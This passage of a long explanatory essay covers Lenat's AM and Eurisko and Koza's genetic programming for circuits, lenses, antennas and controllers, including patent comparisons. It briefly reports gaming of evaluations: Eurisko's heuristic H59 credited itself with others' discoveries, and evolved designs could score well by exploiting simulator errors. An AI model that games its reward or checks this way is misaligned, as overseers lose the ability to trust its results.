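The explanation also fits AM badly. Dietterich pointed out that AM had succeeded without any general knowledge of the world. It then faltered in number theory, where facts about noses and peanut butter would have helped little. Lenat thought that Eurisko had benefited in Traveller from having no preconceptions about naval warfare. The explanation is more convincing if the missing knowledge was about the particular field, but it then partly returns to Lenat's first explanation, since much of what a mathematician knows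 about primes consists of heuristics for working with them.

### What the recovered code can settle

Since the source code was recovered in 2023, outsiders have been able to compare these explanations with the programs. White_Flame described the code as dense and often uncommented, but thought it might be complete. A programmer called seveno4 then got Eurisko running on Medley "with almost no changes".

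seveno4's repository has instructions for compiling, starting and stopping Eurisko, and for changing how much it prints about its activity, but no results. As of October 2026, no public account of a rerun appears to include the figures needed to answer this section's question, such as a hit rate over time or a repeat of the fleet search. The reruns so far have shown that Eurisko was a working program, which some sceptics had doubted, but they have not shown that it could do everything Lenat described.

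A programmer who studied the code of both programs in 2024 found AM almost unreadable despite its many comments, and Eurisko much clearer because of its named slots. This agrees with Lenat's account of why the new representation mattered, but a language that is easier for people to read is not necessarily easier for a program to edit.

The surviving versions of the programs make careful testing difficult. white-flame warns in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so a faithful rerun may need an older copy from the archive. The runnable Eurisko seems to date from 1981. Lenat did much of the later work on machines at Xerox, where he kept the program as a saved image of the computer's whole memory and modified it for years. An early colleague on Cyc remembered that the image was full of forgotten leftovers with unpredictable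 effects, and thought it had almost certainly vanished from every backup. If so, the version behind some of the best-known results may be gone, and its source files alone might not have reproduced its behaviour.

White_Flame found files related to the game Traveller mixed in with Eurisko's, and put a question mark after "Traveller" in the title of the announcement. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller forum, reported that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller files later. Without the 146 units and the battle simulator, nobody can repeat the fleet search as Lenat ran it.

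Even so, the existing files could answer several of the old questions. A reader could check how general CANONIZE was and how much knowledge the "hacks" contained, and could test Dietterich's claim that AM rarely edited Lisp code by counting the edits. AM originally ran on a machine with 256k words of main memory, of which Lisp took up 140k. Running the same rules with far more memory and time would show whether they still produced mostly junk after the first few hundred concepts.

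### A plateau in AM, an interruption in Eurisko

AM's hit rate, the share of its concepts judged acceptable, fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat himself was the judge, and his standard gave AM no credit for anything new to mathematicians, but the fall is too large to dismiss as a matter of taste. AM was still producing concepts when its hit rate fell.

Nobody has published a similar series for Eurisko. In mathematics, Lenat reported 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000, but did not say how many came early and how many late. The hit rates for circuits may not be comparable from one paper to the next. The Traveller work ended with a win, and two years later Lenat began Cyc, which took the place of his work on Eurisko.

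There are still reasons to suspect that Eurisko would have levelled off. Most of its specialized heuristics added nothing to the rules they came from, and its long runs tended to fall into loops that Lenat had to break. Lenat's own judgement that the program had reached a limit also deserves weight, since nobody knew Eurisko better. But by the time he published that judgement in 1987, he had spent three years on a project that depended on its being true. The evidence doesn't include a long run in one field, with no one deleting bad rules in the morning, or a count of the useful results from each hundred hours.

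## How does genetic programming design a circuit?

Lenat had to describe each new field to Eurisko in detail, but Koza's group needed much less preparation to design circuits. They bred programs made of instructions for building a circuit, and scored each program by simulating the circuit it built. The breeding is easier to follow with a small formula than with a circuit.

### Programs as trees

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The tree for x² + 1 has an addition at the top and two branches below it. One branch ends in the constant 1, and the other leads to a multiplication, which has an x on each of its own two branches. Written in the style of Lisp, with each operation before the things it applies to, the tree is:

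`(+ 1 (* x x))`

Each part of the tree, such as `(* x x)` or a single x, is a small program, so the computer can replace one part, called a subtree, with another.

This works only if any subtree can go anywhere, so every operation has to accept any value another operation might return. A random program may well divide by zero, so Koza used "protected division", written %, which returns 1 in that case. With such precautions, every new program runs, though it may still be useless.

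To make the first generation, the computer chooses an operation at random for the top of each tree. It then fills each branch with another operation or with an ingredient such as x, and continues until every branch ends in an ingredient. A depth limit keeps the trees small.

### One generation by hand

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* works through one full generation of the search for x² + x + 1 between x = −1 and x = 1. The population has only four programs, while an ordinary run has thousands or millions. The example scores each program by the area between its curve and the target curve. The table instead adds up the errors at five points, which is easier to check by hand and ranks the four programs in the same order.

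| Program | Formula | x = −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | x² + x + 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | |
| A: `(- (+ x 1) 0)` | x + 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B: `(+ 1 (* x x))` | x² + 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| C: `(+ 2 0)` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| D: `(* x (- -1 -2))` | x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

The computer now selects parents, giving better programs a better chance. In tournament selection, a common method, it draws a few programs at random and takes the best. If it draws two from this population, and may draw the same one twice, A wins 7 times in 16 on average, B 5 times, C 3 times and D once. Bad programs keep some chance because they may contain a useful part. Selection depends only on which program is better, not by how much, so one exceptional program can't immediately fill the next generation with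 its offspring.

In the example, the computer makes the new generation in three operations:

1. **Reproduction** copies A unchanged.
2. **Mutation** takes C, deletes the constant 2 and grows a random subtree in its place, which happens to be x divided by x. The result, `(+ (% x x) 0)`, equals 1 everywhere. The total error falls from 4.5 to 3.
3. **Crossover** takes A and B as parents. It picks `(+ x 1)` in A and the first x in B, and swaps them.

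The swap produces two children. A's child is `(- x 0)`, which is just x and has an error of 7.5. B's child is:

`(+ 1 (* (+ x 1) x))`

This is 1 + (x + 1)x, or x² + x + 1, so its error is zero at every point and the run stops. The child got its squared term from B and the rest from A.

The example is contrived, but it did not require much luck. Each parent has five places to cut, so there are 25 possible pairs of cuts, seven of which produce the target. If all the places are equally likely, crossover between A and B succeeds 28% of the time. In his 1992 book, Koza recommended making 90% of the cuts at operations, because otherwise many crossovers exchange only a single x or constant. That rule helps on most problems, but here it would lower the chance of success to about 10%, because all seven successful swaps exchange an x or a constant for a larger piece.

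This worked mainly because the parents were only one swap away from the target. A harder target requires a long series of changes, and the intermediate programs must score well enough to have offspring. In an ordinary run, crossover produces about 90% of each generation, copying about 8% and mutation about 1%. Architecture-altering operations, which change how a program divides into parts, produce perhaps another 1%. Users often stop after 10 to 50 generations because most of the progress comes early.

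### Growing a circuit from an embryo

A program tree can't serve directly as a circuit diagram, because its branches never rejoin and current needs a closed loop to flow. Koza's group solved this by evolving programs that build circuits. They took the idea from biology, where an egg grows into an animal, and from Hiroaki Kitano and Frédéric Gruau, who had grown neural networks in a similar way.

Growth starts from an embryo, a very simple circuit designed by a person. It includes the fixed parts, such as the source of the incoming signal and the load that receives the output, and at least one wire that the program may modify. The program's instructions change the circuit a piece at a time. Some replace a wire with a component. Others split a wire or component into two, either end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). Some connect a point in the circuit to ground, and others end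 growth at a given place in the circuit.

*Developmental Genetic Programming* shows one such step in a larger circuit. One instruction replaces a modifiable wire with an inductor, and another changes the value of an existing inductor to 0.753 microhenries. An inductor is a coil that resists high-frequency signals more than low-frequency ones, and a capacitor does the opposite. The same source describes an instruction that adds transistors, and argues that this makes the method very general because most modern circuits consist of transistors, capacitors and resistors.

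A simplified program for a low-pass filter, a circuit that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, could work like this:

1. Split the modifiable wire between source and load into two wires in series.
2. Replace the first wire with an inductor.
3. Connect the junction between the two wires to ground with a new wire.
4. Replace the new wire with a capacitor.
5. End growth on the wire that remains.

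The inductor now impedes high-frequency signals, and those that get through can pass to ground through the capacitor. Low-frequency signals mostly reach the load. Each time the program repeats these steps on the remaining wire, it adds another inductor and capacitor. Engineers call this arrangement a ladder because each capacitor looks like a rung in the circuit diagram.

Each component also needs a value. An instruction that inserts a component has a branch of arithmetic attached, much like the formulas in the small example, and the result sets the value. Crossover only swaps branches of the same kind, arithmetic for arithmetic or building instructions for building instructions. A single swap can therefore give one circuit a whole rung from another, including its component values.

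### SPICE as evaluator

Once a circuit had grown, Koza's group tested it with SPICE, a circuit simulator developed at the University of California, Berkeley, which engineers already used to check their own designs. SPICE takes a list of components with their values and connections, and calculates the voltages. It can't analyse some of the randomly grown circuits, and these receive a very bad score.

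The fitness measure turns the voltages into a single number. Suppose an engineer wants a filter that passes frequencies up to 1,000 Hz and blocks those from 2,000 Hz up. She sets the ideal output at 1 volt in the first range and 0 in the second, then adds up how far the circuit's output is from the ideal at several frequencies. The smaller the total, the fitter the circuit. If blocking matters more than passing, she can multiply the errors in the second range by ten. The measure doesn't specify how the filter should work or which components it should use.

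The next table applies this measure to three textbook Butterworth filters, each between a 1,000-ohm source and a 1,000-ohm load. They show how the score changes as a ladder grows, though Koza did not evolve them. The figures are output voltages.

| Frequency | Ideal | One capacitor | Three-part ladder | Seven-part ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 1 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 500 Hz | 1 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
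| 1,000 Hz | 1 | 0.793 | 0.910 | 0.988 |
| 2,000 Hz | 0 | 0.545 | 0.265 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 Hz | 0 | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Total error | | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

A single capacitor is a poor filter, since it can at best halve the voltage when the frequency doubles. It still filters partially, and a longer ladder does better. Because the fitness measure gives credit for partial success, selection can favor better circuits long before any of them meets the specification.

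### From one capacitor to a ladder

In 1996, Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane used genetic programming to design a low-pass filter. Koza reported that the best circuit in the random first generation had a single capacitor that led part of the signal to ground. The best circuit of the whole run combined such capacitors with inductors in the signal's path. It met the specification and had the ladder structure that the engineer George Campbell had patented in 1917.

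Koza thought this kind of start was typical. In the first generation, the best individual usually has only one or a few working parts. If a filter has two capacitors and two inductors, all four probably have to be in the right places, with values that suit one another. If each part had a 1-in-100 chance of being right, a random circuit would get a given part right once in 100 tries and all four right once in 100 million.

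The textbook filters show how much component values matter. The inductor in the three-part ladder is about 0.24 henries. Changing it to 2.4 henries raises the total error from 0.36 to 1.87. The single capacitor's error is 0.95, so selection would favour that simpler circuit even though the ladder's layout is correct. A larger design has to appear with roughly suitable values or survive long enough to acquire them.

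Koza found the same pattern when he bred a controller, a device that keeps a machine at a desired setting. The best one in the first generation didn't come close to meeting the requirements, but it already subtracted the machine's output from the desired value and acted on the difference, which is the basic principle of feedback control. In both cases, the random first generation contained a crude version of the right idea, and later generations added parts and adjusted values.

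Koza wrote that, for most of the human-competitive results he listed, the simulators used more computer time than the genetic programming itself. In a later set of six circuits, his group's runs lasted 80 hours on a machine with 1,000 processors, which is enough time for 288 million one-second simulations. The method needs a very large number of tests to make up for how little knowledge about circuits it uses.

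### Reusing parts

In a plain program tree, evolution has to find a structure again each time the design needs it. A ladder with seven similar rungs would require seven similar pieces of program. Human programmers avoid such repetition with subroutines, which they write once and call repeatedly. Koza's equivalent is the automatically defined function. The program has a main tree and one or more function trees, which all evolve together. The main tree can call the functions with different inputs.

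Suppose the target is x⁸. Without functions, the tree needs eight x's and seven multiplications, 15 items in total. Now let the program have a function F that multiplies its input by itself. The main tree can then be:

`(F (F (F x)))`

The first call gives x², the second x⁴ and the third x⁸. The main tree has four items and the function has three, so the program has seven. For x¹⁶, the plain tree has 31 items and the version with the function has eight. Random search finds short designs much more often than long ones, so using a function can make a regular structure far easier to find.

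A function also lets one mutation change several parts of the circuit. If a function builds one rung and the main tree calls it seven times, a better capacitor value in the function improves all seven rungs. In a plain tree, the same improvement takes seven mutations, and the first few may not help much. A change to the function is also riskier, because a bad value spoils every rung.

Evolution may not use a function well. The main tree may call it only once or never, and sometimes the function contains only a constant. Functions that evolve on real problems are often hard to understand. Crossover usually swaps parts only between matching functions, such as the first function in each of two programs, so that each part keeps a similar role. A fixed order of calls prevents functions from calling each other forever.

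At first a person had to decide how many functions each program had and how many inputs each function took. Later, architecture-altering operations allowed these numbers to evolve during the run. These operations often leave a program's behaviour, and therefore its fitness, unchanged. For example, one may move part of the main tree into a new function that does the same job. Such a change helps only if later mutations and crossovers use the new structure.

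Automatically defined functions are the part of Koza's method most like Eurisko's new concepts. Each function is a new item of vocabulary that evolves because it helps. But it belongs only to one program and its descendants, and it is lost if they die out.

### What people supplied

Circuit design uses more elaborate versions of the five inputs that Koza and Poli listed for every run, plus the embryo and simulator.

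| Input | Formula x² + x + 1 | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | x and constants from −5 to 5 | Capacitors, inductors and wires, with numbers for their values |
| Operations | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, protected division | Instructions that insert, split, connect or end growth |
| Starting structure | None | The embryo, with its source, load and modifiable wires |
| Simulator | None, since the computer can simply run the formula | SPICE |
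| Fitness measure | Distance from the target curve | Distance from the desired voltages at chosen frequencies |
| Run settings | Population size, and how often to copy, mutate and cross programs | The same, with limits on program size |
| Stopping rule | Error below 0.01 | Specification met, or time up |

People also wrote the procedures for selection, crossover and mutation.

Most of this work carries over from one circuit to the next. Koza's group used a single approach for eight circuits, including two filters, an amplifier and a temperature sensor. For each circuit, they mainly had to supply the number of inputs and outputs, the types of component and a fitness measure. That is much less than Lenat wrote for each of Eurisko's fields, and none of it describes how an engineer would solve the problem. Koza stressed that the search does not start with any information about the solution a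 human inventor found, so it is not biased towards that solution.

The short list understates the human contribution in two ways. SPICE contains a great deal of knowledge about how electrical components behave, and without that knowledge the computer could not tell a good filter from a bad one. The choice of ingredients also limits which designs the search can produce. If the ingredients don't include transistors, it can't produce a circuit that needs one. The four operations in the formula example can express the target exactly, but any finite combination of them can only approximate an exponential curve. People usually know whether their ingredients are sufficient only from theory or from experience with similar problems.

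Koza's group tried to shorten the list further with the Genetic Programming Problem Solver, which combined one general set of ingredients with the architecture-altering operations. In principle, a user had to supply little except the fitness measure. But because users gave the search less information about the problem, it needed a very carefully designed fitness measure, an enormous amount of computing, or both.

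### What stays fixed during a run

The inputs in the table stay fixed during a standard run. The computer chooses where to cut the trees by the same rule in the fiftieth generation as in the first, even if a certain kind of cut has failed repeatedly. Standard genetic programming has nowhere to record such failures, whereas Eurisko, after its bad edit to the heuristic H12, wrote itself a rule against repeating the mistake.

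The population preserves some of what the search has found. By a late generation, most of the programs consist of pieces of earlier programs that scored well, so crossover has better material to combine than at the start. The hit rate can therefore change a good deal during a run, even though the procedure stays the same. But this information applies to only one problem, and the next run normally starts without it.

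The fixed procedure also prevents a repeat of H59, the heuristic that assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A program that grows a circuit has no instruction for changing SPICE or the fitness measure. It can still score well by exploiting an error in the simulator, as happened with Eurisko's flip-flop.

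## Which patented inventions did genetic programming reproduce, and what do they prove?

Koza wanted a standard that did not depend on his own opinion of his results, and he relied most on patents. A circuit that scores well in a simulator may still be one that any competent engineer could have drawn. Before granting a patent, an examiner has to decide that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to someone who works in the field. Koza's group argued that if a computer reaches the same invention without having seen it, it has done something that outside experts once judged inventive.

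### The eight criteria

The patent test is the first of Koza's eight criteria for calling a result human-competitive, and a result needs to meet only one of them. Since 2004 an annual conference on evolutionary computation has awarded prizes, the "Humies", for human-competitive results. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) counts how many of the 42 winners from the first ten years met each criterion. Of these, 22 used genetic programming, and most of the others used related methods such as genetic algorithms.

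| | A result qualifies if it | Winners meeting it, 2004–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A | matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself deserve a patent today | 10 |
| B | equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science | 20 |
| C | equals or beats an entry in an archive kept by recognized experts | 8 |
| D | deserves publication as new science, however it came about | 29 |
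| E | equals or beats the latest in a series of ever better human solutions to an old problem | 25 |
| F | equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when people first did it | 25 |
| G | solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| H | wins or holds its own in a regulated contest with people or their programs | 9 |

Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Koza's examples for criterion H include a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. A computer can meet criterion F today by repeating an achievement from 1917.

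### How many patents?

Koza's group put its list of results on the web in December 2003 as *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*. Of these, 23 involved patents, including 21 that related to earlier ones. Eleven of the 21 infringed the earlier patent, meaning that the evolved design fell within its claims, and ten did the same job in another way. The group made these comparisons itself, and many of the patents had expired decades earlier, so no court had reason to rule on them. The other two results, both concerning controllers, were new inventions for which the group had applied for a patent.

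Koza's later total was 31. Koza added a linkage of rigid bars that draws a straight line (patented in Britain in 1841), six lens systems and a vibration absorber (1911). Other tallies differ slightly:

- The 2003 list marks 24 results with an A, although the text above it gives 23. The extra one is a program that arranged a circuit's parts and wiring as well as choosing them, and Koza's 2010 table names no patent for it.
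- The abstract of a talk, ICMLA's *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, counts 14 patents from the twentieth century, while the list has 15.
- Kannappan and colleagues quote a count of 28 that Koza published in 2008, but the dates in his 2010 table put 30 of the results in 2005 or earlier.

A bigger problem with the totals is that four of the 15 twentieth-century entries do not match any particular invention. They are amplifiers, an electronic thermometer, a voltage reference and circuits for calculations such as square roots, and the 2010 table lists only "numerous patents" for each. The table below shows some of the more specific cases, with dates from Koza.

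| Inventor | Patent | What genetic programming produced | Year | Compared with the patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Campbell | 1917 | Ladder filter | 1996 | Infringes |
| Harold Black | 1937 | Negative feedback | 2003 | Same principle |
| Albert König | 1940 | Telescope eyepiece | 2005 | Infringes |
| Harry Jones | 1942 | Controller with a second-derivative term | 2000 | Infringes |
| Noboru Koizumi and Naomi Watanabe | 2000 | Telescope eyepiece | 2005 | Does not infringe |
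| Sang Gug Lee | 2001 | Low-voltage balun, which turns one signal into two opposite ones | 2002 | Does not infringe |
| Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb | 2001 | Tunable filter | 2003 | Infringes |

Only one of the six circuits patented from 2000 onwards has an evolved version that infringes, so the other ten infringing designs on the 2003 list all belong to the 15 older entries. The early patents may have covered basic structures that are hard to avoid, while a recent patent usually covers one of many ways to do a job.

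### Campbell's filter

Campbell worked for the telephone company AT&T, which needed filters to carry several calls on one line. In 1996, Koza's group evolved a ladder filter with seven rungs of two components each, and Koza concluded that it infringed Campbell's patent.

He did not give a running time for this result. The group's computer at the time had 64 processors and did about a seventieth as much work per day as the 1,000-processor machine the group used from 2000. The later 80-hour runs would have taken the older machine more than seven months, so the filter almost certainly needed far less computing than those runs did.

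The specification covered how evenly the filter had to pass low frequencies and how strongly it had to block high ones, with no mention of ladders. The group set these requirements to match the performance of a fifth-order elliptic filter, a design that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s. The target for rediscovering Campbell's 1917 invention therefore came from theory that Campbell did not have. The evolved ladder has 14 components, twice as many as a textbook elliptic filter of this order. In other work, the group did evolve a filter with Cauer's structure.

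A related case involved a 1925 patent by Otto Zobel, another AT&T engineer. A crossover filter has one input and two outputs. In a sound system, it sends low frequencies to the large speaker (the woofer) and high frequencies to the small one (the tweeter). *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* reports that the woofer part of the evolved circuit has a three-rung low-pass section. Evolution had divided the problem into separate filters, although the specification described only what each output should produce.

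### Black's negative feedback

Harold Black's problem was distortion. A long telephone line needed many amplifiers in a row, and each one distorted the signal a little more. In 1927 he thought of feeding part of an amplifier's output back to its input with the sign reversed, so that it partly cancels the incoming signal. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by *A*, and a fraction *b* of the output returns to the input, the whole arrangement multiplies the signal by

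*G* = *A* / (1 + *Ab*).

If *b* is 0.1 and *A* is 1,000, *G* is 9.90. If the amplifier's own gain halves to 500, *G* is still 9.80. The arrangement is steady because it hardly depends on the amplifier's faults, but it loses nearly all of the amplification.

Few engineers wanted to give up amplification. They were used to positive feedback, which increases it. Black applied for a US patent in August 1928 and did not receive it until December 1937. He recalled that the British patent office treated his application like one for a perpetual motion machine, even though AT&T had 70 of the amplifiers working.

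Koza's group gave the computer a general statement of the problem Black had faced, and reported that his solution, negative feedback, emerged almost effortlessly. Their later survey does not list a separate time for this run, but their runs at this stage took 3.4 days on average. The comparison with Black's patent concerns the principle, since negative feedback can take many forms.

The group's explanation was that people get stuck in established ways of thinking, while a program has no beliefs about what should work. Lenat had said something similar about Eurisko's strange fleets. But a person who writes the specification today already accepts Black's idea. If the fitness measure rewards a clean signal at modest amplification, it includes the trade-off that his contemporaries resisted. Doubts about whether the circuit would work also couldn't keep it from being tested, because a simulator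 calculates the output of any circuit in the same way.

### A filter patented in 2001

Until 2001, the patents that Koza's group had matched dated from 1917 to 1974. Koza then turned to patents issued from 2000 onwards because they reflect what engineers can do with modern design software, as he explained in MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents*. *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003) describes how the group browsed recent patents for targets and matched five of them. The group later matched a sixth, Irvine and Kolb's filter.

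The Irvine and Kolb filter is "active", meaning it contains components that can amplify, and "tunable", meaning a user can change which frequencies it passes. Of the six evolved circuits, only the version of this filter infringed the original patent. Each 80-hour run for the six circuits was equivalent to about nine years on a single processor.

For all six circuits, the group took the desired function from the patent and turned it into a fitness measure. They did not give the program the patent's circuit diagram. According to Koza, some of the other five circuits used the patented invention's principle in a structure outside the patent's claims, and others performed the function in a way that did not resemble the original at all.

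### Lenses and antennas

The group also took on six lens patents, and again one evolved design infringed. For König's eyepiece, the best design in the first generation was a single lens that roughly focused the light. The final design had four lenses and fell within the patent's claims. The most recent of the six patents was granted to Koizumi and Watanabe in 2000. The evolved eyepiece did the same job and, according to Koza, did not infringe the patent.

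Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden created the best-known evolved antenna. They designed it for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission and won one of the first Humies for it in 2004. Like Koza's circuits, their antennas grew from programs of building instructions. Each instruction added a straight piece of wire with a given length and angle, and a wire could branch. NASA launched the mission's three small satellites, with evolved antennas on board, in March 2006.

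The published figures for another antenna allow a closer comparison with a commercial product. In *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007) tried to beat a 42-inch antenna sold by Cisco. Antenna gain, measured in dBi, is the strength of the signal in the desired direction compared with that of an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. A simple wire dipole reaches about 2.2 dBi, and Cisco advertised 12 dBi for its antenna.

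Each generation had about 240,000 antennas made of wires, inductors and capacitors. The group measured each antenna's fitness by its simulated gain at a single frequency.

| Generation | Best gain (dBi) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 |
| 6 | 10.06 |
| 10 | 11.98 |
| 25 | 12.31 |
| 31 | 12.43 |

The final design beat Cisco's figure by 0.43 dB, or about 10% more power in the desired direction. It also slightly exceeded 12.41 dBi, the group's estimate of the practical maximum for an antenna of this length.

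However, Cisco's antenna has to work from 2,400 to 2,500 MHz, and the evolved one reached its peak gain only in the middle of that band. Its simulated gain was 11.39 dBi at the lower end and 10.34 dBi at the upper end. Cisco's data sheet gave only the peak, so Koza and colleagues warned that the two could not be compared directly over the whole band. The evolved antenna was also only simulated, while Cisco's was a finished product. The group still claimed that the result met three of the eight criteria, including the one for patents.

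### Does matching a patent amount to inventing?

Koza's group knew before starting that a solution existed for every patent it matched. A search that has found nothing after three days looks much the same whether the goal is close or impossible. People who know a solution exists have good reason to change the settings and try again, but Campbell and Black did not know that one existed.

The fitness measures were also written with hindsight. Someone who understood the finished invention decided which behaviour to reward, and that decision can be a large part of inventing. Koza pointed out that a fitness measure does not include everything the original inventor had in mind, consciously or not, and offered this as one reason why so few of the evolved designs infringed. It may also mean that some of them solved an easier problem than the inventor did. An inventor at a company has to think about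 cost, size and heat, but an evolved circuit only has to meet the requirements in its fitness measure. The antenna's fitness measure, for example, did not reward good performance across the band.

It is also unclear how often the method failed, because the lists of 36 and 76 results contain only successes. In 2001 Koza told MIT Technology Review that he would stop the project on recent patents once he had six, so the number six reflects his plan. The method would be very reliable if the group had tried seven patents to get those six, but much less so if it had tried 60. The group also chose its own targets and could have passed over patents that looked unsuitable.

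Daida, Ampy and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, showed in 1999 that common loopholes in how researchers reported their experiments could make genetic programming look up to 100 times better without any real change to the method. A list of successes like Koza's therefore needs a record of the attempts behind it. The Michigan examples came from data modelling and robotics, so they don't show that Koza's results were inflated.

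These objections do not mean the results were copied, since the runs began with random programs. Ten of the 21 results from 2003 did the same job as a patented invention in a different way, which would be odd if the setup had contained the answer.

The variety of problems also counts in the method's favour, because the group is less likely to have chosen building instructions that led straight to the known answer in every field. Koza noted that many of the successful runs described designs the way engineers in the field already did. The lens programs, for example, listed each surface's curvature, its distance from the last one and the material between them, as opticians do for any lens system. Ordinary notation for lenses, circuits and controllers is unlikely to have contained the solution each time.

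The matched patents are therefore good evidence that genetic programming can find a design that once required a human inventor, provided that someone can specify measurable goals and a simulator can check whether the design meets them. They are much weaker evidence that genetic programming can work out what is worth designing. When MIT Technology Review asked how soon his system would produce something nobody had thought of, Koza laughed and replied, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." A human expert would have had to look through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out. Eurisko also relied on a human to recognize a useful result when Lenat noticed the value of its lifeboat.

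### The controller patent

The two controller inventions avoid the main objection, because here the group had no finished solution to aim at. Most industrial controllers are of a type called PID. They measure the error *e*, the difference between the desired and actual state of a machine, and respond with

*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of past errors) + *K*₃ × (how fast *e* is changing).

An engineer has to choose the three constants to suit the machine. John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a popular rule for this in 1942. In its usual form, the engineer sets the other two constants to zero and increases *K*₁ until the machine oscillates steadily. She then sets *K*₁ to 60% of that value and calculates the other two constants from *K*₁ and the period of the oscillation. Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published improved rules in the 1990s.

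Koza's group evolved new formulas for the PID constants, and also three controllers that did not have the PID structure. In the group's tests, PID controllers using the new formulas and the three new controllers all did better than PID controllers using the older rules. Streeter and colleagues described the machines used in the tests as representative of those in industry. The run that produced the formulas and the new controllers took 28.8 days, more than eight times as long as the group's typical run.

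Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter applied for a patent in July 2002. *Evolving Inventions* (Koza, Keane and Streeter, 2003) presented the work in Scientific American and claimed that evolving programs were producing inventions "novel and useful enough to be patented". The US Patent Office granted patent 6,847,851 in January 2005, naming the three men as the inventors.

The patent supports the claim that the controllers were new and not obvious. But an examiner works mainly from documents and does not test whether an invention works better than its competitors in a factory. People still chose the goal, which was to beat two well-known sets of rules on a fixed set of test problems.

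### Use in industry

US patents normally last 20 years from the application, so this one would have expired in about 2022. The published accounts contain no record of a licence for it or a commercial controller based on it. In 2001 Koza thought companies might become interested in licensing his technology, but only after he had matched more recent patents. He then matched them, but his 2010 survey contains no sign that a manufacturer had adopted any of the circuits or lenses.

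Designs that did the same job as a recently patented invention without infringing the patent would have had the most obvious commercial value. A competitor could have used them to avoid paying for a licence. An evolved copy of Campbell's filter had no such value, because anyone had been free to build the original since the 1930s.

The pattern is similar among prizewinners in the wider field. Kannappan and colleagues list only three of the 42 winning projects in their table as having an industrial setting, and one of those is the lens work by Koza's own company. Six have a government setting, including the NASA antenna, the clearest case of an evolved design that someone built and used.

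## Why did genetic programming level off, and where did it not?

Between the late 1980s and 2002, Koza's group went from toy problems to inventions it could patent, and Koza attributed much of this progress to faster computers. The table summarizes his record of the five systems the group used. A petacycle is 10¹⁵ ticks of a processor's clock.

| System | Period | Petacycles per day | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Typical results |
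|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp machine | 1987–94 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 Transtech processors | 1994–97 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64 Parsytec processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 | Matches for twentieth-century patents |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–02 | 30 | 13,900 | 12 | Matches for patents issued from 2000 onwards |

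Koza counted the 29-day run behind the patented controllers as one more tenfold step.

He linked this growth to Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubled about every 18 months. But his figures imply that the Lisp machine ran at about 25 million ticks per second and each Pentium II at about 350 million. Faster clocks account for a factor of 14, and using 1,000 processors accounts for the other factor of 1,000. Newer chips also did more per tick, so they account for somewhat more of the growth than this, but the group got most of its extra power by buying more machines.

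Each result also took more computing on the later machines. If every parallel machine ran constantly between the first and last years listed, each result took about 11 petacycles on the Transtech machine, 67 on the Parsytec, 1,200 on the Alpha and 1,800 on the Pentiums. The estimate is crude, since the periods overlap and no machine is always busy. The later problems were also harder, so the rise doesn't mean that the method got worse.

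This is not recursive gain. More processors let the system test more candidates, but it still generated them in the same way. People paid for those processors, and none of the evolved circuits went into the group's next computer. If there had been recursive gain, later results would have taken less computing time on the same hardware, and Koza's record contains no sign of that.

### The forecast of 2010

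Koza expected the trend to continue. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes a decade later and less than a minute after two decades (he wrote 48 seconds, but the percentage he gave works out to 29 seconds). He predicted "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results, and that the results would become more impressive.

Much of the computing power did arrive. Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, noted in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (2022) that clock speeds had stuck at around 3 GHz and that growth now came from using many processors at once. This suits genetic programming, because different processors can test different candidates. Langdon used 16 processor cores at 3 GHz, which supply about 4 petacycles a day. Seven such computers would match Koza's thousand Pentiums, even before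 counting instructions that do 16 calculations at once. A shortage of computing power is therefore an unlikely reason for any slowdown.

The Humies, annual prizes for human-competitive results, give a rough measure of how genetic programming's output of such results changed. In the list of winners compiled by Kannappan and colleagues, genetic programming won 10 of the 14 prizes in 2004 and 2005, but only 12 of the 28 from 2006 to 2013, and the kind of work that won also changed.

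| Winning work by genetic programming | 2004–05 | 2006–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical devices, such as antennas and lenses | 4 | 0 |
| Quantum algorithms | 2 | 0 |
| Software and algorithms for checking or searching | 2 | 3 |
| Games and puzzles | 1 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 2 |
| Computer vision | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

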